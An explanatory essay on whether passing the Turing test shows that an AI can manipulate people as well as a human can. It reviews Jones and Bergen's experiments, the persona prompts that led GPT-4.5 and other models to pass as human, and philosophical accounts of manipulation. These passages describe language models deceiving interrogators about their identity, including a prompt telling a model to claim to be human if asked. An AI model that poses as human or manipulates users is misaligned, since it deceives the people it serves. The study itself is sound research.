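# Does passing the Turing test show that an AI can manipulate people as well as a human can?

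## The imitation game and the meaning of manipulation

The Turing test is a game of text conversation in which a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. For most of the test's history, people argued over what it shows about intelligence. A different argument has come up since *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported that several large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce language) pass it under suitable instructions. A machine that passes has led people to believe something false about what it is, so the result looks like evidence about deception, and perhaps about manipulation in general. The strength of that evidence depends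 on the rules of the game and on what "manipulation" covers.

### Turing's game

Turing first described the game without a machine. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, but this helps little because the man can also write that he is the woman. So that their voices don't give anything away, the players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, a device that sends typed text down a wire.

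Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Read literally, this compares the machine with a man who is also trying to deceive, by pretending to be a woman. Later in the paper, Turing gave the woman's part to a man, and the version now standard has one person, one machine and an interrogator who must say which is which. In that version only the machine has to deceive, since the person is trying to convince the interrogator of something true. Researchers call the person and the machine "witnesses", which was Turing's own word.

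Turing had witnesses communicate by typed text to separate their intellectual capacities from their physical ones, and the interrogator can ask about almost any subject. His sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. The witness declines to write the sonnet, saying it never could write poetry, then takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Witnesses may also brag about their charm or strength, since the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. Turing assumed that the machine would do best by giving the answers a man would naturally give, and some of those answers have to be lies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, a machine that refused to lie on moral grounds would lose quickly, because the interrogator could ask whether it was a machine.

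Turing also made a forecast, which people often mistake for the rule for passing his test. He expected that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the percentage and the time limit belong to the prediction, and anyone running the test can set them differently. This confusion led to claims in 2014 that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had fooled 33% of the judges, more than the 30% in Turing's forecast. The trial was very small, and even if its result is taken at face value, judges who are right two times out of three can evidently tell the chatbot from a human.

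### What counts as a pass

The criterion in use today is stricter than Turing's forecast. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, interprets the goal of Turing's set-up as a judge doing no better than chance over repeated choices. Experimenters now express this as a win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Guessing between two witnesses gives a win rate of 50%, so a machine passes if its win rate cannot be distinguished from 50%.

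That figure has this meaning only in a three-party test, where the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to and judges a single witness. Turing imagined a forerunner of this test in a 1952 BBC broadcast, which Shieber quotes. A jury questions a witness and repeats this many times, sometimes with a real man, so that the jurors cannot just answer "machine" every time. In a two-party test, a score of 50% means little unless one also knows how often the same judges call real people human.

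Jones and Bergen give two reasons to think the three-party test is harder for a machine. First, the interrogator can compare the machine with an actual person, rather than with a mental picture of how people talk, as in the two-party test. Second, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. In the two-party test, an interrogator may badly misjudge what proportion of witnesses are human, and a trusting one may judge every machine to be human. Jones and Bergen conclude that a good score in the two-party test shows that people might easily mistake a machine for a human, whereas a score of 50% in the three-party test shows that they cannot tell the two apart.

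Jones and Bergen acknowledge a weakness in this criterion. A machine passes when the experiment fails to find a difference between it and a person, and a small or careless experiment will miss most differences. Suppose a machine wins 7 games out of 20. Its win rate is 35%, but a fair coin gives 7 heads or fewer in 20 tosses about one time in eight, so by the usual statistical standards the result would not rule out a true rate of 50%. Interrogators who guess without reading the answers would also produce a "pass". To guard against this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators reliably pick the person over ELIZA, they are at least paying attention. A win rate clearly above 50% would be stronger evidence, since guessing does not produce it, though Jones and Bergen know of nobody who has made that a condition for passing.

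### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, uses "persuasion" as the umbrella term for influence that shapes what someone believes or does and that the person could in principle resist. It distinguishes persuasion from coercion, which works through threats or incentives too strong to refuse. Persuasion in this sense includes both rational persuasion and manipulation, and deception is a special case of manipulation.

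Suppose a door-to-door salesman is selling burglar alarms. He points out that the back door has a flimsy lock, shows the householder the police figures for the street, and compares the alarm's price with the insurer's discount. This is rational persuasion because he supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and the householder can check them and say no.

Now suppose he says that thieves broke into three houses nearby last month, when he knows they did not. This is deception, because he deliberately gives the householder a false belief. The householder may reason correctly from that belief and still buy an alarm because of burglaries that never happened.

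Or suppose he tells no lies at all. He describes one real burglary, years ago and on the other side of town, in which a child was asleep upstairs. He keeps coming back to it, asks where the householder's own children sleep, and has the contract on the table before the fright wears off. El-Sayed and colleagues class this kind of thing as fearmongering, whose techniques include inflating a minor danger by repetition and treating an isolated incident as a trend. It is manipulation without a false statement. (It may well leave the householder with a false idea of the risk, which shows how close the neighbouring categories lie.)

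Their full definition of a manipulative output from an AI system has three parts. The system produces the output in a way that is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The output works by exploiting heuristics (mental shortcuts) and cognitive biases (the predictable errors they lead to), or by misrepresenting information. It does so in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making or their autonomy in making the decision. Because the definition depends on likely effects, one can apply it to a language model without first settling whether the model intends anything.

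*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a later DeepMind paper (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), restates the framework and uses it as the basis for a set of experiments. It defines manipulation as the subset of persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It separates manipulation from nudging, which means changing how a choice is laid out, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues had counted some ways of arranging a choice as manipulative.

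Both papers distinguish between the harm in the process of manipulation and any harm in its outcome. In announcing the 2026 paper, Google DeepMind (2026) contrasts an AI model that gives someone facts for a good healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad one, but the definition of manipulation doesn't require a bad outcome. The salesman has manipulated the frightened householder even if the new alarm later scares off a thief. Honest persuasion can also end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone whom good arguments persuade to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. An attempt at manipulation can also fail, so Akbulut and colleagues measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how far people's beliefs or actions change afterwards (its efficacy). The claim that a machine manipulates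 "as well as" a human is mainly about efficacy.

Philosophers disagree about where these lines fall. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, substantially revised March 2026), groups the rival accounts into a few rough families. In one family, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, and an influential version adds that it must be hidden, so that the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware. The lie about the neighbours fits this version, but the frightening story fits only if the householder does not see what the salesman is doing. A salesman who openly telephones every evening until the householder gives in does not fit, yet people commonly count such nagging as manipulation. Broadening the account to cover every influence that is not strictly rational would include too much, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does to the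 body or a good suit at a job interview.

Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, this is the most influential account. It covers both the lie and the panic but has trouble accounting for the nightly telephone calls. If manipulation is instead pressure that stops short of coercion, the calls clearly count, but the quiet lie does not. Some philosophers therefore accept either trickery or pressure as sufficient. Others, including Shlomo Cohen in a 2025 book, deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures the concept, and hold that cases shade into one another.

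The DeepMind framework draws on several sides of this dispute without settling it. Its definition covers both exploiting biases and misrepresenting facts, and its list of manipulative strategies includes threats and social pressure. That breadth is probably an advantage for studying what machines do to people. However, El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body.

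### Which human?

"As well as a human" can mean as well as an average person, a trained professional persuader, or the best human persuaders. If one salesman sells an alarm at one door in fifty and another at one door in five, both perform at a human level, but a machine could match the first without coming close to the second.

Turing wrote of an "average interrogator", but as Jones and Bergen point out, he did not say whether the players should be laypeople or experts, or what incentives they should have. Jones and Bergen used laypeople as both interrogators and human witnesses, with students in one group and paid online participants in another. To succeed, they write, a machine must appear "more human than half of the real people it is compared to". A pass therefore shows that a machine is about as good at seeming human as an ordinary member of such a group. Research on persuasion has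 sometimes used more demanding comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies that compared models with political consultants and with people who had a financial incentive to persuade.

Shieber reduces the traditional argument about the Turing test to two premises: an agent that passes the test produces sensible replies, and an agent that produces sensible replies is intelligent. Critics have mostly accepted the first premise and rejected the second. The argument about manipulation has the same form. Its first premise is that a model that passes can convince ordinary people in a short typed conversation that it is human, about as reliably as a real person can. Its second is that anything able to do this can manipulate people as well as a human can.

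Under the definitions above, passing a Turing test seems to involve some manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues class a model's signalling that it is human as misrepresentation of identity, a form of deception, which they treat as a kind of manipulation. But the interrogator in a Turing test knows that one witness is a machine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives trickery in games as a case of manipulation that may not be wrong. The false belief also concerns only who or what is typing. Convincing a householder that a chatbot is human doesn't show that the chatbot can get him to buy an alarm. The inference from passing the test to human-level manipulation holds only if an AI that can seem human can also manipulate what people believe and do about other things, and can do so as well as the humans it is being compared with.

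## What the experiments reported as passes did and found

Claims that a machine has passed the Turing test go back about fifty years. Before 2025, the best-known claims came from games easier for the machine than the three-party test, or from experiments with generous scoring.

### Claims before 2025

In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues built PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. But because they only read transcripts, they could not follow up on a suspicious answer. The role also made the imitation easy, because a paranoid patient can dodge a question or change the subject without seeming less human.

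The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) write in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that critics complained it rewarded gimmicks and relied on untrained judges who had to decide quickly. Most of the chatbots used scripted replies and could not keep up a coherent conversation for long. After judging the 2008 contest, an Oxford philosopher and his students wrote in a journal that they had easily told the machines from the people, but Warwick and Shah (2015) report in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* that the group got only five of its nine games right.

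Warwick and Shah also ran the 2014 trial at the Royal Society in London that made Eugene Goostman famous. The judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, as in a three-party test, but the scoring was different. A judge could mark each witness as "human", "machine" or "unsure", and could call both of them human. An "unsure" verdict on the machine gave it a point. The claimed pass rests on ten successful conversations out of about thirty, judging by the reported success rate of 33%.

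In one of the ten, the judge asked the chatbot how heavy it was. Eugene Goostman, which played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, answered that his grandfather had taught him not to volunteer information, and asked where the judge was from. The judge, an expert on robotics, marked both witnesses as human. Under the standard test's rules, the judge would have had to choose between them. Warwick and Shah themselves point out that a machine that sent no messages could pass under their scoring. Another chatbot at the same event was silent because of a technical fault, and its judge put "unsure". Three verdicts like that in every ten would have been a pass on their reading of Turing.

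Large language models did much better than these chatbots, at first in two-party tests. In 2023, more than 1.5 million people played the online game "Human or Not?", in which they chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. Players paired with a bot recognised it only 60% of the time, according to *Who are you?* (2026). However, Rahimov and colleagues note that the players had no clear instructions and that some of the humans pretended to be machines for fun. Both make a bot harder to pick out, regardless of how well it imitates a person.

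*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a public online test of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. With the best prompt tested, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 22% for ELIZA. The same interrogators judged real people to be human 66% of the time, so GPT-4 did not match humans even though its rate was close to 50%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports a controlled follow-up. According to the summary in *Identity from the Outside* (2026), interrogators in that experiment judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. The paper's title slightly overstates this result, since interrogators still judged real people to be human more often than they did GPT-4. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was judged human 77% of the time with a persona prompt, though this was also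 in a two-party test.

Models of that generation failed badly in three-party tests. Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran ten games of about seven minutes each over WhatsApp, and the interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) set no time limit in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. Their interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine in 97% of cases, according to Rahimov and colleagues.

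### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen reported a very different result two months later in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), which grew into their 2026 paper. They first ran the experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who averaged 21 years old and took part for course credit. They then repeated it with 158 people, averaging 39 years old, from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered both experiments, which means they put their hypotheses on record beforehand.

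Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, in random order. The interrogator chatted in two windows on a split screen, one with another participant and one with a machine. The interrogator wrote first in each window, and the two sides then had to alternate messages of at most 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that their speed would not give it away. After five minutes at most, the interrogator had to say which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. They did not learn whether they had been right. The analysis covers 1,023 games. The typical game lasted just over four minutes and ran to eight messages, so interrogators usually saw about four replies from each witness.

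The four machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. The "no-persona" prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the human players' instructions, a description of the screen, recent news, and details that the other players would know, such as the pay or the current course schedule. The "persona" prompt added a character to play, a young and rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this character in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models.

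Each interrogator played four games, against GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMA with the persona, one of those two models without the persona, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA. The win rates were as follows.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
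| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators had a real person in one window and GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt in the other. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human nearly three times out of four, and in both groups they chose it significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

The result for LLaMA is less clear. With the persona prompt, it beat the human witnesses in the games with Prolific workers, but it won 49 of 108 games (45%) with undergraduates. That is close enough to half to count as a pass by the usual criterion. However, its true win rate with such students could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so they may be able to tell LLaMA from a classmate somewhat more often than not.

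The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 percentage points and LLaMA's by 18. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Both no-persona models scored significantly below 50% with the undergraduates but not with the Prolific workers, so by the letter of the criterion they failed with the first group and passed with the second. I would not read much into the pass, since each model played fewer than eighty games with the Prolific workers.

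All six witnesses did worse against the undergraduates, by 6 to 21 points. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with one another and could ask about the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus. The students also asked more logic and mathematics questions, but this doesn't explain the gap, because they were more accurate than the Prolific workers with nearly every kind of question. A machine's win rate therefore depends on the judges and the humans it competes against, as well as on the machine itself.

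### The fifteen-minute games

Interrogators might have needed more than five minutes to notice something wrong, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and a fifteen-minute limit. Interrogators could not end the conversations early. Participants played four rounds, two of them as interrogator. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. The typical conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

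Across 396 games, GPT-5 won 59%, LLaMA 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's result is a good one for working through the statistics. It won 89 games out of 150, a rate of 89/150 = 0.593. The standard error, which measures how much a rate like this would vary from one experiment to another by luck alone, is

√(0.593 × 0.407 / 150) ≈ 0.040.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 7.9 percentage points, on either side, so it runs from about 51% to 67%. This excludes 50%, so GPT-5 probably did better than the humans it played against, but with three fewer wins the interval would have included 50%. Jones and Bergen call the result marginally significant because they tested several hypotheses, and running more tests makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance. After they corrected for this, the probability of a result at least this far from 50% by luck alone rose from 0.023 to 0.05.

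LLaMA won 84 of 151 games, and the same calculation gives an interval from 48% to 64%. That interval includes 50%, so the result is "not distinguishable from chance". Interrogators clicking at random could also produce such a result, but random clicking would have given ELIZA about 47 of its 95 games, and interrogators chose it in only 16. They must have been reading the answers, and the experiment could detect a large difference.

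ELIZA's results cannot show that the experiment would have detected a small difference. Suppose a machine's true win rate is 45%, so that people can tell it from a human slightly more often than not. An experiment with 150 games would find a win rate significantly below 50% only about one time in three, and otherwise the machine would pass. GPT-4.5's results in the five-minute games are the most convincing in the paper because they are well above 50%.

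Jones and Bergen conclude that the models' performance holds up in longer conversations. That seems right for fifteen minutes, but there are hints that extra time helps the interrogator. Among Prolific workers, LLaMA's win rate was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the fifteen-minute ones, while ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, though either drop could be due to chance. In the five-minute experiments, interrogators who spent longer on a game were more accurate against LLaMA. Within the fifteen-minute games, however, interrogators who exchanged more messages did no better.

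### The dispute over whether this is a pass

GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt has passed the test as researchers usually run it, with ordinary people as judges and a few minutes of typed conversation. Critics mostly want a harder test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, responded to the preprint in a newsletter post, *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. He argues that the experiment made the test artificially easy, and that fooling many people for a few minutes is far short of fooling a trained judge for hours. He credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that the details were less convincing than the headline. Marcus also thinks that even a harder test would show little about intelligence.

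**Lay judges.** Jones and Bergen reply that a lay interrogator is part of what most people regard as the standard test. Turing also said, in his 1952 broadcast, that the jury "should not be expert about machines". Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted interrogators' accuracy in any of Jones and Bergen's three experiments. But Jones and Bergen relied on participants' own reports of what they knew, and they accept that some experts in AI or psychology might be able to tell humans from machines reliably.

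There is some reason to think people could learn to spot the machines. In the earlier public test of GPT-4, Jones and Bergen found that participants were better at detecting language models if they knew more about them or had played more games. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It had language models read pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiments and judge which one had a human witness. The best judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78% of the time, while human interrogators in the five-minute games were right about 53% of the time across all six machines. Some of the transcripts feature ELIZA or a model without a persona, so we can't infer from the 78% how well Claude would do against the persona-prompted GPT-4.5 alone. Still, the conversations evidently contain clues that most people miss.

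Rahimov and colleagues make a related criticism of the five-minute experiments. Participants played both roles over eight rounds, which might have confused them, and interrogators got worse as they went on, which should not happen in a good test. They also see a problem in the fact that only about three in four interrogators could identify a program as simple as ELIZA. Jones and Bergen found the effect of repeated rounds only among the Prolific workers, and the fifteen-minute version, with two games per interrogator, gives this effect less chance to occur. Jones and Bergen also found that many people who judged ELIZA to be the human did so because it was too rude or sarcastic to fit their idea of an AI.

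**Short games.** The authors answer this objection with the fifteen-minute experiment, though they agree that a test lasting an hour or more would be more exacting. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 three-party games in Finnish against OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. The games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers expected the model to fail, since there is much less Finnish than English text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of the judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine, and 3 were too unsure for their answers to count either way.

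This is a pass by the criterion the researchers registered in advance, but a weak one. Without the three undecided judges, the machine's win rate is 48%, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 66%. The study also didn't include a weak chatbot like ELIZA to show that the judges could detect a poor imitation. Although the games were long, the average judge asked only about five questions, and each participant had to judge one pair of witnesses while answering someone else's questions. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games contained roughly twice as many exchanges. Nobody seems to have run the test that Marcus describes, with a trained judge and hours of real conversation.

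The participants in San Diego received nothing extra for a correct verdict, and Jones and Bergen concede that incentives might make people more discerning. Rahimov and colleagues included an incentive in one of two tests with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks. The first test was simple and lasted two minutes. The participant had one chat window and always met an AI. The second lasted five minutes and had two windows, a short quiz to screen out inattentive people, and a 50-cent bonus on top of 50 cents of basic pay. Both the interrogator and the human witness got the bonus if the interrogator chose correctly. When the model had instructions to act human, 18 of 41 participants identified it as the AI in the simple test, compared with 22 of 31 in the harder one.

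People did much better in the second test, scoring 71% rather than 44%. But the researchers had changed the layout, length, screening and pay together, so we can't tell how much the money contributed. They also used a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), compared with 405 billion for the LLaMA model in San Diego. A small bonus and a better layout may be enough to help people identify a very weak model, but we don't know whether they would help with GPT-5.

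**A hand-picked prompt.** Marcus objects that the models had to be coached to sound like a slangy young introvert, which he compares to Eugene Goostman's cover story. He also says that "ChatGPT" lost to ELIZA without the coaching. GPT-4o scored 21% and ELIZA 23%, a gap far too small to be meaningful, though merely matching ELIZA is still a poor result for a modern model. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions, and that ELIZA's behaviour also comes entirely from rules a person wrote. With no prompt, a language model would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt.

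I find this reply mostly convincing. Jones and Bergen chose the best of several prompts and then tested it on new participants, which avoids the problem of using the same games both to choose a prompt and to measure how well it works. The prompt does change who deserves the credit, though. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

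In the Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer. The suggested prompt describes a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes casually and imperfectly, forgets details, avoids sounding like a textbook, and claims to be human if anyone asks. This persona is quite close to the one the researchers in San Diego had arrived at by trial and error. The similarity suggests that a model can work out how to seem human if someone first asks it to think about that, a step the no-persona prompt did not include. Matching the lengths may also have helped the machine by removing one obvious difference between the witnesses.

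Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which means that, strictly speaking, they could distinguish it from a human. Rahimov and colleagues, discussing GPT-4's earlier score of 54% in a two-party test, argue that a machine should never outperform people at being human, and that a score above 50% indicates a faulty experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so if two people competed as witnesses, one might well win most of the time because of their personality or way of writing. A machine can likewise win by fitting the interrogator's idea of a human better than most humans do. They admit that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This makes little difference to whether people can pick out the human, since interrogators who are wrong 73% of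 the time can't.

All of these tests use typed text, and machines have so far done much worse in speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers in a studio talking with nine speech systems, including voice versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the conversations lasted between 20 and 60 seconds. The researchers put them online as a game, mixed with recordings of two people talking, and asked listeners whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. By September 2025 they had 2,968 verdicts from 397 people. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

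None of the nine systems passed, even though the researchers had told them to play human roles and had discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI. The systems' grasp of the conversation was close to human level. Listeners recognized them mostly by how they sounded, because their rhythm was regular, their emotion was flat, and they had few of the hesitations and breaths of ordinary speech. The listeners could not ask their own questions, and doing so would probably have made the task even easier. Familiarity with AI helped these listeners, though it had not helped the interrogators in San Diego. The most experienced group was right 79% of the time and the least experienced 64%. The systems were from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

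## The case that passing shows a human-level ability to manipulate

A program that can pass for a person in typed conversation can keep up a false identity, as confidence tricksters also have to. There are at least three ways to argue from this that it can manipulate people as well as a human can. They start from the lie the machine has to tell, the range of questions it has to handle, and the roles a convincing imitation could take over. The people who supplied the main ideas mostly stopped short of that conclusion, so the versions below add the premises needed to reach it.

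### The argument from deception

1. To win, the machine must make the interrogator believe something false, namely that it is the human.
2. The interrogator knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and can question both of them.
3. Interrogators believe a machine that passes about as often as they believe the real person, or more often.
4. A machine that can deceive people who are on their guard can also deceive people who are not, and about other things besides its own identity.
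5. Deceiving people is a way of manipulating them.
6. Therefore, a machine that passes can manipulate people as well as a human can.

Jones and Bergen hold the first of these premises. They call the test "a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people", by which they mean making people falsely believe that the model is a real person. They warn that someone could use such a model to spread misinformation or for social engineering, which is tricking people into handing over money, information or access. In UC San Diego's account, Jones describes the test as "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be really good at it. But he and Bergen don't claim that the models manipulate people as well as humans do. They suggest that tests lasting an hour or more would better show how models would perform in a long social engineering operation.

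In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) see the Turing test as a possible "red flag" for chatbots that could exploit people, and think it may become more useful for monitoring fraud and political influence. They also point out that no mature method exists for measuring how well chatbots deceive. A red flag is a reason to investigate a chatbot, but it does not show whether the chatbot can manipulate people as well as a human can.

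The conditions of the game make the machine's success impressive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the program has to survive questioning by someone who knows that a machine is present, not just fool observers who suspect nothing. In 19% of the five-minute games in San Diego, interrogators asked outright whether a witness was human. The machine had to make everything up, while the human witness could draw on a real life. Some critics have argued that this makes the test unfairly hard for machines.

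But because the human witness is honest, the game never compares the machine with a human deceiver. The win rate measures how often interrogators believe the machine's false claim to be human over a person's true one. A high rate shows that the machine deceives well, but not whether a person telling a lie would have succeeded as often.

Turing's original game includes a human deceiver, the man who pretends to be a woman. Temtsin and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with such deceivers in an experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They ran 37 games in which a man imitated a woman and 37 in which the model imitated a human, with different participants in every game and no time limit. The men fooled the interrogator in 21 games (57%), while GPT-4 Turbo did so in one. Interrogators also found the men harder to judge, taking about 24 minutes on average, compared with 14 for the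 machine.

We can infer little about current models from the machine's failure, because GPT-4 Turbo is old and its prompt asked for formal language, which may have hurt its performance. The men's success is more informative, because they came from the university community and were not professional deceivers, yet interrogators picked them as the woman at least as often as they picked the real woman. If this is typical, an ordinary person who lies about who they are in a text chat can be believed as often as someone telling the truth. A machine that does the same has matched an ordinary person at this game, which is well short of showing that it has the skill of a good con artist. With only 37 games, though, the men's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 72%.

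GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in San Diego is higher than the 57% for men posing as women, but the two experiments had different judges and time limits, and passing for a woman may be easier or harder than passing for a human. A fairer comparison would have a machine and a man tell the same lie to the same person. Jones and Bergen mention a reading of Turing's paper on which both pretend to be women, so neither has the advantage of telling the truth, but they did not run that version. Even then, the test would compare their ability to deceive only for a lie about identity.

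A bare pass also involves less deception than the argument assumes. Interrogators who merely guess will choose the machine half the time, but they have not acquired a false belief. The experiment asked interrogators for their confidence on a scale that went down to "total guess", but a win counted as a win whatever they put. Suppose that interrogators either fall for the machine or guess. If the share who fall for it is d, the win rate is

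d + (1 − d)/2.

A machine could pass with a 50% win rate without convincing anybody, if every interrogator simply guessed. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games. Taken at face value, this means that it misled interrogators in 46% of them if the rest were guesses, and in more if some interrogators recognised the machine. That is good evidence of deception, whereas LLaMA's 56% in the fifteen-minute games is compatible with rather little deception.

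Even the interrogators GPT-4.5 fooled acquired only one false belief, about which chat window had a person behind it. The mistake did them no harm, and nobody asked them to do anything afterwards. Someone asked for their savings by an online acquaintance has more to lose, so they have good reason to stop and think, and they can call the bank or a relative before paying. On the other hand, they are probably less suspicious at the start, because the interrogators' only job was to catch the machine and most people chatting online aren't looking for one. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more, so we can't infer from them that an AI that can deceive people about its identity can also deceive them about other things.

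### The argument from generality

1. If no amount of typed questioning can tell a machine from a person, the machine can do anything in text that the person can do. Otherwise, an interrogator could find the difference by asking for the thing it cannot do.
2. People can manipulate one another in text.
3. Language models have passed the Turing test.
4. Therefore, they can manipulate people in text as well as a human can.

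This argument is attractive because a reader can respond only to the words. If a machine writes exactly what a skilled swindler would have written, and the target believes the same things about the sender, the message should work equally well. It also follows Turing's reasoning about intelligence, which relied on the interrogator being free to ask about almost any field of human activity.

The most similar current argument is also about intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. One of the four authors, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, Chen and colleagues assess increasingly demanding tiers of evidence. The lowest, the "Turing-test level", covers basic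 literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think that leading language models have reached the first two.

Johnson's account does not involve manipulation, but someone might argue that a machine with general intelligence as broad as a human's presumably has the human ability to manipulate as well. That does not follow from the commentary's own standard for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence does not require mastery of everything, since no individual person can do every cognitive task. Many intelligent people are bad at selling things, even to someone with an obvious reason to buy, and a generally intelligent machine could have the same weakness.

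The argument therefore has to rely on the first premise, which describes an ideal test. Interrogators may ask anything for as long as they like, and the machine passes if they still do no better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a version in which the machine's behaviour must match a human's over an entire lifetime. Such a test could cover manipulation, because an interrogator could spend months letting both witnesses try to sell her things and notice if only one of them ever tempted her. It would be hard to deny that a machine that passed could manipulate people as well as a human can.

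At most, passing shows that the machine can manipulate people as well as the human witness it was compared with. If that witness was a poor manipulator, the machine could pass without being a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the witness's skill among the things that affect how much a success shows, along with the length of the questioning, the interrogator's expertise and the number of games. To show that a machine could match a professional manipulator, experimenters would have to use one as the witness. In the San Diego experiments, the witnesses were students and online workers, and the machines did best when they played a rather introverted young person, a persona not obviously suited to manipulating people.

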